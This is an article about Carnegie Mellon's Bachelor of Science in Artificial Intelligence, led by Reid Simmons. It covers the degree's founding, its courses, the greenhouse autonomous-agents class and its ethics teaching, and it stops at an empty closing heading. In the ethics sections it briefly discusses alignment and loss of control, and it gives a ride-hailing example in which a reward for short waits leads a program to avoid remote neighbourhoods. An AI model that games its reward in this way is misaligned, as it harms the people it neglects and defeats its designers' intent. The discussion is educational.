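# Reid Simmons and Carnegie Mellon's Bachelor of Science in Artificial Intelligence

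## How the degree came about and what Simmons did

The School of Computer Science (SCS) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh runs the Bachelor of Science in Artificial Intelligence. SCS announced the degree on 10 May 2018 and opened it to students that fall. It was the first distinct major in artificial intelligence (AI) at a US university. Reid Simmons, a roboticist who joined the faculty in 1988, has directed it from the start.

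The planners of the AI major thought AI had outgrown its usual place as a specialty within computer science and could fill a degree of its own. They also wanted technical courses to address ethical questions. At the launch, Simmons predicted that other universities would follow.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote the first AI program at Carnegie Mellon in the 1950s, and the university later created the world's first department of machine learning, the study of programs that improve at a task by finding patterns in data. By 2018, as Aupperlee reported in *In a first, you'll be able to major in artificial intelligence*, it offered doctorates in machine learning, robotics, human-computer interaction and language technology, but had no equivalent for undergraduates.

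### Simmons's career

Simmons earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the State University of New York at Buffalo, then a master's and a doctorate in AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His official biography, Carnegie Mellon University's *Reid Simmons*, describes research on self-reliant robots, which must work for long periods in surroundings nobody has mapped or prepared for them. It also describes research on robots among people, especially how robots can communicate without words, through gesture, movement, displays of emotion and the distance they keep.

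In 2004 SCS gave Simmons its Allen Newell Medal for Research Excellence. *Reid Simmons Wins Allen Newell Medal for Research Excellence* (Steinberg, 2004) lists some of the robots behind the award. Xavier found its way around the hallways of a campus building, and Nomad searched for meteorites in Antarctica. Valerie, the "roboceptionist", sat at the entrance to another campus building and answered visitors' questions. Grace was used to work on polite ways of moving through a crowd, such as standing in line and walking beside someone. Randal Bryant, the dean at the time, said that a mobile robot combines many areas of research. This also makes it hard for a student to build one, since perception, planning, language and learning are usually taught in different courses and often in different departments.

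Before the AI major opened, Simmons spent two and a half years as a program director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of US academic research. He oversaw the National Robotics Initiative and started a new program on autonomous machines. Its call for proposals, NSF's *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)* (2016), offered $16.5 million for 25 to 40 projects on physical systems that can assess their own limits, act on vague instructions, learn from experience and take ethical norms into account. One example was a drone that turns off its camera when it points inside a private home. The call lists Simmons first among five program officers. It is not known which of them wrote the passages on ethics, but Simmons was helping to run a program that treated ethics as a research problem for engineers well before he began promising the same outlook in an undergraduate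 degree.

Simmons has continued his research while directing the major. He is research director of AI-CARING, an NSF-funded institute, where he works on ways to help older adults with cognitive difficulties. In AI-CARING's *Reid Simmons*, he describes software that learns how a person usually prepares a meal, detects when the person seems stuck and offers a gentle prompt.

### Four years of talk, then a few months of work

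Simmons gave the fullest account of the planning in an interview with High, which Forbes published in May 2018 as *Carnegie Mellon Establishes The First Undergrad Degree in AI*. He said the school had been considering the degree for about four years and began putting it together in earnest in the fall of 2017, well under a year before the announcement.

In June 2017 Andrew Moore, then dean of SCS, laid groundwork for the degree by launching CMU AI, an initiative to coordinate research and teaching across the field. In *Carnegie Mellon’s AI Program Aims to Better Prepare Students*, Moore told Vanian (2017) that the school taught the components of AI well, including machine learning and computer vision, and now had to think about "the science of putting it all together." A digital assistant or a robot needs several kinds of AI at once. Moore said he had learned while working at Google how rare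 people with that combination of skills were.

EdScoop's *What the country’s first undergrad program in artificial intelligence will look like* reports that the university already offered nearly two dozen courses in AI and related fields, so the speed of the planning is less surprising. Students could take single courses or a concentration, add a second major in robotics or pick up a minor in machine learning, but Simmons complained that no full curriculum gave them a structured way through the courses. He told High that students came to Carnegie Mellon for AI and then struggled to assemble the mathematics, statistics, algorithms, sensing and planning they needed.

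Simmons also argued that the field had matured. This matters more to whether AI deserves a major than student demand does, since demand can justify a major in almost anything. In the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *CMU’s Reid Simmons to head first AI major at a U.S. university*, he said that researchers now understood enough to teach the subject rigorously, including why its techniques work. By this argument, a degree could give students lasting foundations rather than the collection of tricks an earlier one might have taught.

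Interest in AI surged in the 1980s and then collapsed, in a slump that people in the field call an "AI winter." Simmons thought the memory of that slump was one reason Carnegie Mellon had waited. He said the school wanted to be sure that the new boom was more than "a flash in the pan," because a second collapse would leave graduates "with nowhere to go."

To settle that worry, the school carried out what Simmons called "a little bit of a market survey". Staff contacted some of the major companies, and Simmons told the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle that they were basically unanimous in saying they would hire however many graduates the program produced. This is weak evidence for a separate major. Simmons did not say how many companies replied or what the school had asked them, and saying yes did not commit them to hiring anyone. More importantly, a company eager to hire any Carnegie Mellon computer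 science graduate could give the same answer whatever the diploma was called. Simmons was more careful two years later, when he said in *CMU's AI Undergraduate Program Will Confer Its First Degrees* (Spice, 2020) that the market for bachelor's degrees in AI was only then facing its first test.

Moore publicly justified the degree by citing the same shortage of specialists. Aupperlee reported that he also felt too many of the school's computer science graduates were going to entertainment companies and too few into work that would make the world better. On the day of the announcement, Moore was at a White House summit on AI with the university's president.

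SCS had no AI department, and Simmons remarked that it was odd to build an AI degree without one. Specialists were spread across the school. Spice (2018), in *Carnegie Mellon Launches Undergraduate Degree in Artificial Intelligence*, listed six units that would supply teachers: the Machine Learning Department, the Language Technologies Institute, the Robotics Institute, the Human-Computer Interaction Institute, the Institute for Software Research and the Computer Science Department. Faculty from the university's colleges of humanities, public policy and engineering would join them, particularly on ethics and the effects of AI on society. The gap that Simmons complained of probably arose because each unit could offer courses in its own specialty but none was responsible for the whole undergraduate subject.

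### The terms of the launch

Students applied to SCS rather than directly to the AI major. They spent their first year mostly on shared courses in mathematics and computer science, then chose to major in computer science, computational biology (which was only a year old) or AI. Those who chose AI entered the major in their second year.

The school capped the major at a total of 100 students across the second, third and fourth years, or 30 to 35 new students a year. SCS had about 735 undergraduates at the time, so the AI major could hold roughly 14 percent of them. ITPro's *First AI undergraduate degree launches in the US* gave the 100-student cap as the annual intake, about three times the real figure. Pittsburgh Magazine's *CMU Launches America’s First Degree in Artificial Intelligence* reported both the cap and the intake correctly.

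Simmons told High that the AI faculty was "huge" and that campus space, especially dorm rooms, limited the number of students. He expected the program to grow if demand held up. In the meantime, the school might have to turn away some students who declared for AI, but he pointed out that they could still major in computer science and concentrate on AI courses. That was a reasonable thing to tell disappointed applicants. But if computer science with AI courses was an acceptable second choice, the AI major mainly added a required and coherent path rather than access to the subject.

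For the first fall, the school made an exception to the usual timetable and let a limited number of second- and third-year students apply if they had completed a substantial number of relevant courses. These courses evidently did not have to be in AI, since Simmons later recalled that most of the 18 students in the first cohort had not taken an AI course before they joined. Two students from that cohort received the program's first degrees in May 2020.

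### What "first" means

The university's claim depends on the difference between a major and a track. A track, or concentration, is a group of AI courses within another degree, such as computer science or computer engineering. The student meets that degree's requirements, fills some of the remaining course slots with AI, and graduates in that field. An AI major has its own requirements, including core AI courses that every student must take. On launch day, the Associated Press (2018) reported that many American universities had AI tracks but that Carnegie Mellon was the first with a distinct undergraduate major. Simmons made the same distinction when he told Spice that the school could now shape what a degree program in AI means, "as opposed to offering courses related to AI."

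The claim to be first depends on the words "at a US university", which Simmons left out of another remark in the same announcement: "We want to be the first to offer an AI undergraduate degree". The University of Edinburgh, in Scotland, formed a Department of Artificial Intelligence in 1974 and began teaching undergraduates in the same academic year. The department launched a joint degree in Linguistics with Artificial Intelligence in 1982 and another in Artificial Intelligence and Computer Science in 1987. A joint degree divides the student's time between two subjects, so a strict reader might not count these. The university's *Teaching*, a history of its computing courses, also records a single-honours degree in AI alone, which is the closest match to Carnegie Mellon's major, but it doesn't give the year that degree started.

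Edinburgh's dates are also relevant to Simmons's point about the AI winter. In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, Howe (2007) places the British slump earlier than the American one Simmons had in mind. In 1973, the scientist James Lighthill attacked much of the field in a government-commissioned review, and academic confidence in AI stayed low for a decade. The department, which Howe led from 1977 to 1996, started its undergraduate courses and its first joint degree within that decade. Its staff had no existing courses to copy, so they based each syllabus on their research. A university could therefore teach AI to undergraduates through a slump, although a student of linguistics with AI had a second subject to fall back on, unlike a student with an AI major.

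The claim holds up better within the United States, with one possible exception. In its history *How Far We've Come*, the University of Advancing Technology in Tempe, Arizona, traces its present AI degree to 2005, when it launched the program as Artificial Life Programming. Students in the program must create a machine that can learn. If the school adopted the present name before 2018, it had a bachelor's degree in AI before Carnegie Mellon did, but the history gives no date for the change.

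National statistics cannot settle the matter. The US classification of academic programs had a category for AI long before 2018, and Raine's *Where the AI Program Market Goes From Here* counts 151 completions in it in 2014. That total covers every level from certificates to doctorates, so it does not show whether any of them were bachelor's degrees.

The most curious precedent is from Carnegie Mellon itself, where Jared Leinbach arrived in 1984 to study mechanical engineering. After four semesters he moved to what is now the Dietrich College of Humanities and Social Sciences, which let students define their own majors, and he defined one in AI. Neural networks were causing excitement at the time, and the university had just hired Jay McClelland, a leading neural network researcher, as a professor of psychology. Leinbach and his adviser put together courses in computer science, cognitive psychology,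 linguistics and philosophy, plus a couple of classes at the University of Pittsburgh. He then had to persuade professors in all those fields to read and approve the plan, which he remembered as "a bit of a heavy lift". He graduated in 1988, the year Simmons joined the faculty and 32 years before the AI major had its first graduates.

Spice, writing for the university, conceded that the degrees of 2020 were therefore not its first in AI. Leinbach's case doesn't contradict the claim about the major, because his program had one student and ended with him. It does show that the idea was old and the obstacle largely organizational. Leinbach had to persuade each discipline himself to get a single diploma, while in 2017 the departments reached an agreement that covered all later students.

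### Simmons's share of the credit

Simmons was the public voice of the AI major in 2018, but accounts of its creation describe a joint effort. He told High that "we" had put the curriculum together by combining the strengths of several departments, and Spice named the school as the degree's creator. The official biography states only that he "helped found" it. Neither High nor Spice credited him with a particular course or with the design as a whole, and he was on leave at the NSF during the academic year in which the serious planning took place. The wider push to join up the school's AI teaching came from Moore.

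Simmons's clearest role has been running the program. He has directed it since its launch and has also taught in it. By 2020 he was also working with colleagues across the university on specialized AI courses and ways to open the subject to students outside the major.

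## What students study and how it differs from computer science

The AI major has the same foundation in mathematics and programming as Carnegie Mellon's computer science degree, but also requires courses in AI, ethics and the study of the human mind. Simmons listed the subjects for High in 2018, and *AI Degrees on the Rise* gives a later count of the courses: seven in mathematics and statistics, five in computer science, three in AI and one in ethics, plus others in human cognition, perception and language, machine learning, and human-computer interaction.

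### The requirements by group

The mathematics courses cover calculus, linear algebra, probability and statistics. A machine learning program typically improves by reducing a number that measures its errors. Calculus shows which way to adjust the program to lower that number, and linear algebra makes it possible to handle a huge number of adjustments at once. Students need probability and statistics to draw conclusions from noisy or incomplete data, such as readings from a robot's sensors.

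Students take computer science courses in programming languages, data structures (ways of organizing information in memory), algorithms, parallel computing, computer systems and the theory of what computers can and cannot compute. These courses teach students to write programs, including AI programs, that run correctly and reasonably fast.

Simmons named ten core AI subjects. Symbolic reasoning, search and planning belong to symbolic computation, which works with explicit symbols and rules. Machine learning and graphical models draw on statistics, and graphical models represent how uncertain facts depend on one another. Game theory deals with several decision-makers whose interests may conflict. Computer vision, natural language, robotics and human-AI interaction connect programs to the physical world and to people.

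With only three required AI courses, students must learn several of those subjects together and go deeper through electives. They must also meet requirements in perception and language, machine learning, and human-computer interaction, so they cannot spend every elective on a single subject such as neural networks. Simmons told The Next Web (2018) that students would learn the theory behind the subjects as well as how to use and develop AI techniques, which would prepare them for graduate work.

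Outside the technical subjects, every student takes at least one course in ethics and one in cognitive psychology or cognitive science, which cover how minds perceive, remember and decide. That knowledge is useful for designing systems that people must understand and trust.

### From first year to graduation

Students who entered the School of Computer Science in fall 2019 could start Concepts of Artificial Intelligence in January 2020, midway through their shared first year. Simmons taught the course, and anyone applying to the AI major had to take it.

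According to its syllabus (Simmons, 2020), *Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* had 14 classes of 80 minutes each over seven weeks. It began with the history of AI and with search, then moved to constraint satisfaction, which means finding a solution that follows a set of rules, such as a school timetable without clashes. The next topics were probability, decisions with uncertain results, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The last weeks covered decision trees, neural networks and other kinds of machine learning, with one class on ethics. Guests from the robotics company Bossa Nova and the bank JP Morgan described AI in their industries. Four homework assignments, mostly programming, made up 60 percent of the grade.

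The course finished at the end of February, so students had tried the subject before they chose a major that spring.

Prerequisites largely determine the order of courses in the second and third years. Introductory AI and machine learning require programming and linear algebra, and a student must pass one of these two AI courses before taking an advanced course such as Autonomous Agents. Our student could spend the second year mainly on data structures, algorithms and probability, take the introductory AI and machine learning courses by the end of the third, and fit ethics and cognitive science around them. The student would then take Autonomous Agents in the fall of 2022 and graduate the following spring.

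Students find specialties during the degree. Shashank Ojha, one of the first two graduates, arrived in 2016 planning to major in computer science with minors in machine learning and robotics. After switching to the AI major, Ojha met the robotics professor Maxim Likhachev and, Spice reported, discovered a passion for planning, which combined theory with practical work. Likhachev's courses led Ojha to others in related areas of robotics.

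### A greenhouse run by software

Simmons and Stephanie Rosenthal, who teaches in the Computer Science Department, first offered Autonomous Agents in the fall of 2019. An autonomous agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on its own to reach a goal. In this course, the agent's goal is to grow radishes and lettuce for weeks without human help.

Rosenthal and Simmons (2023), in *Autonomous Agents*, explain that most existing courses on autonomy were for graduate students and focused on mobile robots or self-driving cars. They wanted undergraduates to combine several AI techniques in the physical world without first learning to steer a robot. They considered smart homes, traffic control and network security, but equipping several teams at once would have been too difficult. Simmons, who has spent his career on robots that must run unattended, gave a blunter reason in Spice (2020),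 *The Salad Days of AI*: most of the alternatives were robots, and the chance that a robot would work for two weeks was "very low."

Three undergraduates built the first greenhouse, the TerraBot, in the summer of 2019. It is a ten-gallon fish tank with a water pump, red and blue lights, and fans. Sensors measure temperature, humidity, light, soil moisture and the water left in the reservoir, and a camera photographs the plants. Each unit costs about $400. Radishes usually flourish, but lettuce needs more precise conditions, so only the better agents grow it well.

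Students start with a simple program that runs the greenhouse badly, and they improve it over the semester. First they rewrite its instructions as a finite state machine, a set of named conditions such as "watering" or "waiting" with rules for moving from one to another. In teams of three, they then add computer vision to separate the leaves from the background and judge the plants' health. Later assignments include predicting sensor readings with machine learning, tracing a fault to the sensor or wire that probably caused it, and having the program explain why it did or did not act. Students also write schedules that stop tasks from competing for the pump, lights or fans.

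Twice a semester, the teams run their agents on the real greenhouses for two weeks. They can restart the program without penalty during the first run. During the second, they lose marks for restarting it, and the reservoir holds only a liter and a half of water.

Students in the early classes tested their agents too little. When a sensor broke or gave odd readings, some agents failed to turn the pump off after watering. Rosenthal and Simmons added two lectures on testing, a separate testing assignment and a daily status email that each agent sends to its team. They also gave students a simulator that covers days of growth in minutes, because real plants grow too slowly for students to find errors by testing on them.

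Even a well-tested agent could fail if it received bad information. Spice reported that faulty moisture sensors affected every team in the fall of 2020. In the second growing period, the sensors showed plenty of water in soil that most teams had never watered, and the instructors allowed one manual correction to save the plants. Vicky Zeng, an AI major, concluded that a designer has to anticipate errors. One solution was to limit how many days an agent could leave the plants without water, whatever the sensors showed.

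The fall 2021 class rated the course 4.8 out of 5, although only nine students took it that year. Enrollment rose to 28 the next fall. The course gives students practice in what Moore had called "putting it all together." A greenhouse can fail because of the camera, the model, the schedule or a loose wire, and the team has to find the cause.

### Does AI need a major of its own?

Simmons argues that students do better with a planned sequence of AI courses than with courses taken "here and there," as he put it to EdScoop, because researchers understand AI well enough to teach it rigorously. His argument also depends on a largely implicit premise that a computer science degree leaves too little room for AI. Otherwise, students could get the same education by filling a computer science degree with AI courses.

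Later work on national guidelines complicates the claim about rigor. Professional societies publish recommendations for computer science degrees roughly every ten years, and Simmons served on the AI subcommittee for the latest version, CS2023. Two other members, Eaton and Epstein, report in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* (2024) that there is no universal agreement on what an AI curriculum should contain. Some AI researchers who commented on a near-final draft complained that it neglected classical techniques, while others found it archaic because it lacked modern deep learning. Large language models also came into wide use in the 18 months between the first draft and the final version, so the committee had to add them.

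Simmons may still be right that AI has principles worth teaching. Search and probability still work now that chatbots have arrived, and both remain in CS2023. But because people disagree about the rest of the subject, an AI degree needs to be revised more often than a degree in an older field.

The same guidelines give some support to the claim about room. They set minimum classroom hours in AI for every computer science student, and further hours for those who focus on the subject:

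| Topic | Every computer science student | Additional hours for those who focus on AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fundamental issues | 2 | 1 |
| Search | 5 | 6 |
| Representing knowledge and reasoning | 2 | 2 |
| Machine learning | 4 | 6 |
| Applications and effects on society | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 18 |

The 16 hours of AI make up about 6 percent of the 270 hours that CS2023 requires across all of computer science, and four of them overlap with algorithms or mathematics. The previous guidelines, from 2013, included no AI that every student had to study. Even CS2023's version for students who focus on AI adds only about as much depth as a typical undergraduate AI course. Robotics, planning, natural language and computer vision, all on Simmons's list of core subjects, remain optional. His seven-week introductory course had almost 19 hours of class, more than the time CS2023 requires for AI in an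 entire computer science degree.

However, Eaton and Epstein stress that they kept these minimums low so that small colleges could meet them. Simmons's distinction between the two fields is harder to defend against Carnegie Mellon's own computer science degree, which leaves considerable room for AI, as his advice to disappointed applicants implied. Rosenthal and Simmons found that computer science majors made up 46 percent of the students in Autonomous Agents, compared with 36 percent for AI majors. The course's only prerequisite is one introductory class in AI or machine learning, so students can take some of the school's most advanced AI teaching without majoring in AI.

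The argument for a separate AI major at Carnegie Mellon therefore depends on its planned sequence of courses. AI majors have to cover the wider field, including cognition and human-computer interaction, which a student interested only in machine learning might skip. Enrollment figures cannot show whether that produces better AI specialists.

The planned sequence also leaves less room for other areas of computer science. CS2023 divides the field into 17 areas, including security, networking, data management and graphics. A student who uses an elective for robotics cannot use it for one of these. When the degree was announced, Simmons told Spice that the computer science degree teaches students to think broadly about methods for many kinds of task, while the AI degree would focus on how complex inputs, such as images and language, are used to make decisions or enhance human abilities.

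The school says AI majors receive the same grounding in computer science and mathematics as other computer science students. The later count of requirements is consistent with this, since 12 of the 16 courses in the four groups it gives numbers for are in mathematics, statistics or computer science. This should reassure a student who worries about having only narrow skills if AI goes out of fashion, though the student still gives up advanced courses in other areas.

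The Star's *Can a major in AI help students in a shaky job market?*, a New York Times article from July 2026, quotes Charles Isbell, a computer scientist and chancellor of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who was comfortable with this kind of degree. He was not worried about universities "adding a few courses to what are already quality CS degrees." He worried instead about institutions trying to move into the field without that base. However, his university has no stand-alone AI degree, and his remark could equally support leaving AI inside computer science. The heavy overlap with computer science protects AI majors from a narrow education, but it also makes their degree less distinct.

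### What has changed since 2018

The official outline of the curriculum has barely changed since the 2018 announcement. Carnegie Mellon University's 2026 admissions page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists computer science, mathematics, statistics, computational modeling, machine learning and symbolic computation. Most of the visible changes are in the choice of courses and in who can study AI.

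By July 2026, the university had approved 33 courses for the major, according to The Star, compared with nearly two dozen AI courses in 2018, though the two figures may not count the same things. Since at least May 2024, Carnegie Mellon students in any other major have been able to take AI as a minor or an additional major, both of which Simmons had told High to expect.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, was not on Simmons's 2018 list of subjects. Under CS2023, every computer science student is now expected to learn the basics of how it works. Simmons's later syllabus for *Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* forbids ChatGPT and similar tools for written assignments unless an assignment allows them. For programming, students may use tools such as Copilot to summarize or write code, but they must design the solution themselves, write their own prompts and hand in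 every prompt they used.

Under the same syllabus, students trace algorithms by hand in class, which shows whether they can follow each step without software. The policy on coding assistants is looser in Simmons's *Autonomous Agents* course. Students may use them if they disclose it, but Simmons warns on the course page that those who rely on them will get much less out of the class.

The largest physical addition is the AI Maker Space, a workshop where students build and test AI projects. When the degree was announced, Simmons told EdScoop that the university was discussing a dedicated lab for the major, but the space it ended up with is for everyone. Aupperlee (2021), in *CMU Invites Students To Explore Artificial Intelligence*, reported that it opened in November 2021 with Simmons as director. Simmons wanted students from engineering, business and fine arts to use it as well. It opened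 fully to students in spring 2022, with support from JPMorgan Chase. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *A space for imagination*, students need only some introductory training to work there.

The workshop occupies 1,900 square feet in the university's business school. R3A's *Carnegie Mellon University SCS AI Makerspace* describes a netted area for flying drones, a raised table for robots, and workstations for vision and speech projects. The workshop also has a mock smart home with a living room and kitchenette, where students can test household technology. Lindahl (2024) found the workshop still busy three years after it opened, with students and faculty from different disciplines working on projects together.

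## How the degree teaches ethics and the effects of AI on society

In 2018 Simmons told Spice that the AI major would strongly emphasize ethics and social responsibility. Every student would take an ethics course, and technical courses would also cover ethical questions, an approach educators call embedded ethics. Students could also do independent projects in AI for social good, which applies AI to public needs such as health care, transportation or education.

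The ethics course was the only compulsory part of the degree's teaching on ethics and the social effects of AI. Simmons told EdScoop that the school would also encourage faculty to bring "notions of social responsibility" into the core AI courses and encourage students to choose projects for the public good.

### Simmons's reasons

Simmons told the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle that people can use almost any technology "for good or for ill", and that people who intend no harm can easily cause it by not paying attention. The second point is more useful for deciding how to teach ethics. An engineer who trains a hiring program on a company's past decisions may never notice that it has learned the company's prejudices. The engineer has to compare the results for different groups of applicants to detect them, and a machine learning course is a natural place to teach this.

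He also told EdScoop that AI systems exist "to assist people, not to replace them in any way". He gave the Chronicle examples that resemble his own research with older adults: a voice in the ear that coaches a trainee through preparing food when no teacher is there, or a reminder to turn off the stove.

Alexander Litzenberger, one of the program's first two graduates, soon tested that principle by founding Agot, a company that uses computer vision to follow a restaurant order as staff prepare it and then add up the bill. Litzenberger told Spice that cashiers were in effect doing data entry, and said the company's vision was "to autonomously manage a restaurant". The system could also monitor how well employees performed. An owner could use it to give cashiers more time with customers or to employ fewer cashiers, so Simmons's principle depends on employers as well as on the engineers he teaches.

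In 2018 Simmons thought ten years was "probably too short a time frame for AI to have a radical impact". He expected that by then there would be more cars with automatic braking and lane-keeping, the beginnings of a boom in self-driving cars, and home assistants that book appointments and order goods. In late 2026, that forecast already looks too cautious. AI has changed how people write, program and study. At Carnegie Mellon, instructors across disciplines have redesigned courses to use it as a teaching tool, according to the university's *Navigating the AI Era with a CMU Focus on Critical Thinking* (2026).

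The Chronicle article also mentions Elon Musk's warning that "superintelligence" could become an "immortal dictator" that people could never escape. It quotes no direct answer from Simmons, and then describes the required ethics course and his plan to bring ethics into the science courses.

### What an ethics course covers

The university's outlines of the degree do not name the courses that meet the ethics requirement. Carnegie Mellon University's *Educational Offerings* lists many possible courses, including classes on privacy, on fairness and accountability, and on machine learning, ethics and society. The two courses below are examples of what an undergraduate can study, although it is unclear from their descriptions whether they meet the AI major's requirement.

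Ethics and Policy Issues in Computing is the broader of the two. One description, Carnegie Mellon University's *Ethics and Policy Issues in Computing*, starts with whether autonomous robots should make life-and-death decisions, including choosing targets and launching weapons. It then covers who may observe people's friendships, purchases and movements, and whether social media traps users in bubbles of opinion.

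The spring 2022 syllabus, Carnegie Mellon University's *Ethics and Policy Issues in Computing* (2022), has two 80-minute classes a week. Michael Skirpan and Sarah Fox, who taught it that year, divided the semester into six parts:

| Part of the course | Weeks | Topics include |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical thinking for engineers | 1–2 | Risk, machine action, how to argue about technology |
| How technology is governed | 3–4 | Privacy law, user consent, content moderation |
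| Harms and biases | 5–7 | Gender, race, policing, algorithmic fairness, environmental damage |
| Markets and monopolies | 8–9 | Manipulation, addiction, monopolies, labor |
| Reliable machines | 10–11 | Accountability, explainability, trust in robots |
| New technology and the future | 12–13 | Uncertainty, deepfakes, gene editing, science fiction |

A typical class had a 45-to-50-minute lecture, a short poll and an activity. For the midterm, students wrote a case study or short story in which a technologist's choices harmed someone, then made an article or video to help other people think through the problem. At the end of the semester, groups presented an area of technology ethics to the class and to invited members of the public, who helped grade them on whether a non-expert could follow the presentation. Each undergraduate also wrote a paper of about eight pages that took a position and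 answered objections to it. For example, a student who favored regulating advertisements on social media had to explain what the regulation should look like.

The philosophy department offers the other course, *AI, Society, and Humanity*, which deals only with AI and robotics. Alex London teaches it through case studies of current or near-future technologies. Students examine how a system could affect individuals and communities, how to measure those effects, and when in a product's development someone could have foreseen and dealt with them. The last question is especially useful to future engineers, because a problem is usually cheaper to fix in a design than in a product that people already use.

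### AI safety and catastrophic risk

Neither course description mentions alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They also list no class on catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of a very capable system. The closest were Skirpan and Fox's classes on trust in robots and on "Uncertainty, Unprecedented Innovation, and Risk", where they may have discussed these dangers.

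A course for students outside the major probably did cover alignment. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, which requires only basic programming and high school algebra, ended its spring 2022 lectures with "Human Compatible AI", according to its course page, *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *Human Compatible* is also the title of a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping AI under human control. AI majors would have little reason to take the course, since it is for people who don't have time to learn the mathematics that the major requires.

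Both 2022 syllabuses predate ChatGPT, and their teachers may have changed them since. But the omission matters more for this degree than for most, because some of its graduates will build these systems. One defense is that a semester is short and that surveillance and biased software were already harming people. Another is that alignment is partly a technical problem, which students might understand better in a course on reinforcement learning, where they write the rewards that a program learns to maximize.

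### Ethics inside technical courses

Simmons gave EdScoop two examples of embedded ethics. A machine learning course might have a section on fairness and implicit bias in algorithms, and a computer vision course could use socially useful class projects. The fairness section would teach students to look for harm in their own work, while the vision projects would show them good uses of the technology without necessarily requiring them to consider its harms.

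Slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, show what such a section might contain. They pair machine learning with the question of which measure of fairness an engineer should favor in a given setting when the measures conflict.

Suppose a bank uses a model to choose borrowers from two groups of 100 applicants each. In one group 60 people would repay a loan, and in the other 30 would. A perfect model would approve those 90 people. It is fair by one measure, because everyone in both groups who would repay gets a loan. But it approves 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other, so it fails a measure that requires equal approval rates. To pass, the bank would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not. A student can calculate both measures, but still can't tell from the results which one the bank should use.

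For reinforcement learning, the slides likewise include a question about how the choice of reward in a ride-hailing app could disadvantage some people. If the program is rewarded only for short waits, for instance, it may learn to keep drivers away from remote neighborhoods. This is also a small case of the alignment problem, because the reward its designers chose leads the program to do something they didn't want.

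Carnegie Mellon carried out at least some of this plan. Liberal Education's *R. U. Robot Ready?* (2019), an account by one of the university's teachers, reports that technical courses in the AI major included modules on ethical practices. It does not name the courses or say how long the modules were. The clearest example is Simmons's *Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, a course required of every applicant to the major, which had one class on ethics. But that class was separate from the technical material, whereas Simmons had described fairness as part of learning machine learning.

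In *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, the teachers went further and promised ethical discussions throughout the semester and small projects on how AI systems "can become biased and problematic". Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science also promises all its first-year students an introduction to "computational ethics as a core value", but doesn't say what the introduction covers or how long it lasts.

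Embedding ethics is difficult for teachers because a specialist in computer vision may know little moral philosophy, and a philosopher may not know where bias enters a vision system. In *College AI Courses Get an Ethics Makeover* (Hsu, 2018), Fei Fang, who teaches AI at Carnegie Mellon, said that AI researchers usually work on the AI while philosophers and legal scholars discuss its implications. Fang wanted the two groups to work together more closely.

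AI and Humanity, a first-year seminar at the university, covers ethics and the effects of AI on society, but it belongs to the humanities college, so it is not a standard part of the AI major. A humanities teacher and the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh teach it together. Liberal Education describes students reading Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.* alongside the autobiography of Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, to compare ideas of personhood and property. They also visited companies developing self-driving cars. In the summer of 2019, four students went on to take a research course about technology in education. One of them, from the School of Computer Science, asked how learning from a physical robot, rather than a tutor on a screen, might affect a child's sense of being able to act and change things.

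### AI for social good

Fang's course, Artificial Intelligence Methods for Social Good, began in the spring of 2018, a few months before the AI major opened. Fang planned for at most 30 students but had to make room for more. Hsu reported that one reading described software that randomizes road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport so that an attacker cannot learn the schedule. Another described using machine learning to estimate economic activity in five African countries from satellite images. For the final project, students proposed a way to use AI on a social problem.

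By 2024 the course covered planning, optimization, game theory and machine learning, with case studies in public health, food and agriculture, security and the environment. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Methods for Social Good* (2024) also lists the ethics of AI as a special topic, along with ways to measure whether a project did any good. Such measurement is important because a model can perform well on a computer and still not help the people it was meant for.

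Undergraduates need three mathematics courses covering linear algebra, calculus and probability, all of which AI majors study anyway. According to a Carnegie Mellon University assignment list, their individual project can be either a contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website, or a public blog that explains research on AI for social good.

Projects with a good cause also raise ethical questions. Fang helped develop software that lets drones with heat-sensing cameras spot people and animals at night, and a conservation group was testing such drones against poachers in African national parks. The same software could track anyone who crosses a park after dark. Students working on such a project need to think about who will control the drones and what happens to the recordings, as they would with a commercial product.

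Students in the AI major still choose whether to do independent projects of this kind. A 2024 copy of Carnegie Mellon University's page for the degree describes them as an "option" but does not give the number of students who do them.

### Does ethics teaching change what engineers do?

Carnegie Mellon requires more ethics teaching than many universities do. *Do I Have to Take This Class?*, a review of 250 computer science degrees worldwide, found that almost half the universities offered no course in computing ethics. But requiring a course is easier than showing that it works. Students have to learn to recognize an ethical problem, notice one years later in a project at work, and act on it, perhaps despite a deadline or against a manager's wishes. An exam or essay at the end of the semester can test only whether they recognize the problem when it is put in front of them.

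Recent research has concentrated on classroom teaching. *The AI Policy Module* (2025) reports a trial of teaching material on AI ethics and policy, meaning the use of regulation and governance to guide how AI enters society. The researchers first tried the material in an introductory machine learning course, then tested an expanded version in a graduate course on computer science ethics. They saw a need for it because policy was almost absent from computer science teaching, although 30 to 40 percent of computer science students were open to careers related to it. A classroom trial can help teachers improve their material, but it cannot show how students will behave as engineers. Results from graduate students in an ethics course may also not apply to undergraduates who study the same material as part of a technical course.

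None of this evidence comes from Carnegie Mellon. Simmons and the university have described what the AI major teaches about ethics, but those accounts don't include any measurement of its effect on students. The effect is hard to measure because every AI major must take an ethics course, which leaves no comparison group within the program. Computer science majors at the same school are an imperfect substitute because they chose a different degree and may also have taken ethics courses.

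Skirpan and Fox wanted their students to develop "practical and reproducible mental habits", which is close to the attentiveness that Simmons hoped for. But they graded essays, presentations, short answers and participation, so a student could do very well without examining any code. A teacher in a technical course could test the habit directly by handing out data that is biased against one group, leaving fairness out of the assignment, and seeing how many students check for bias.

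## Graduates, employers and the spread of AI degrees

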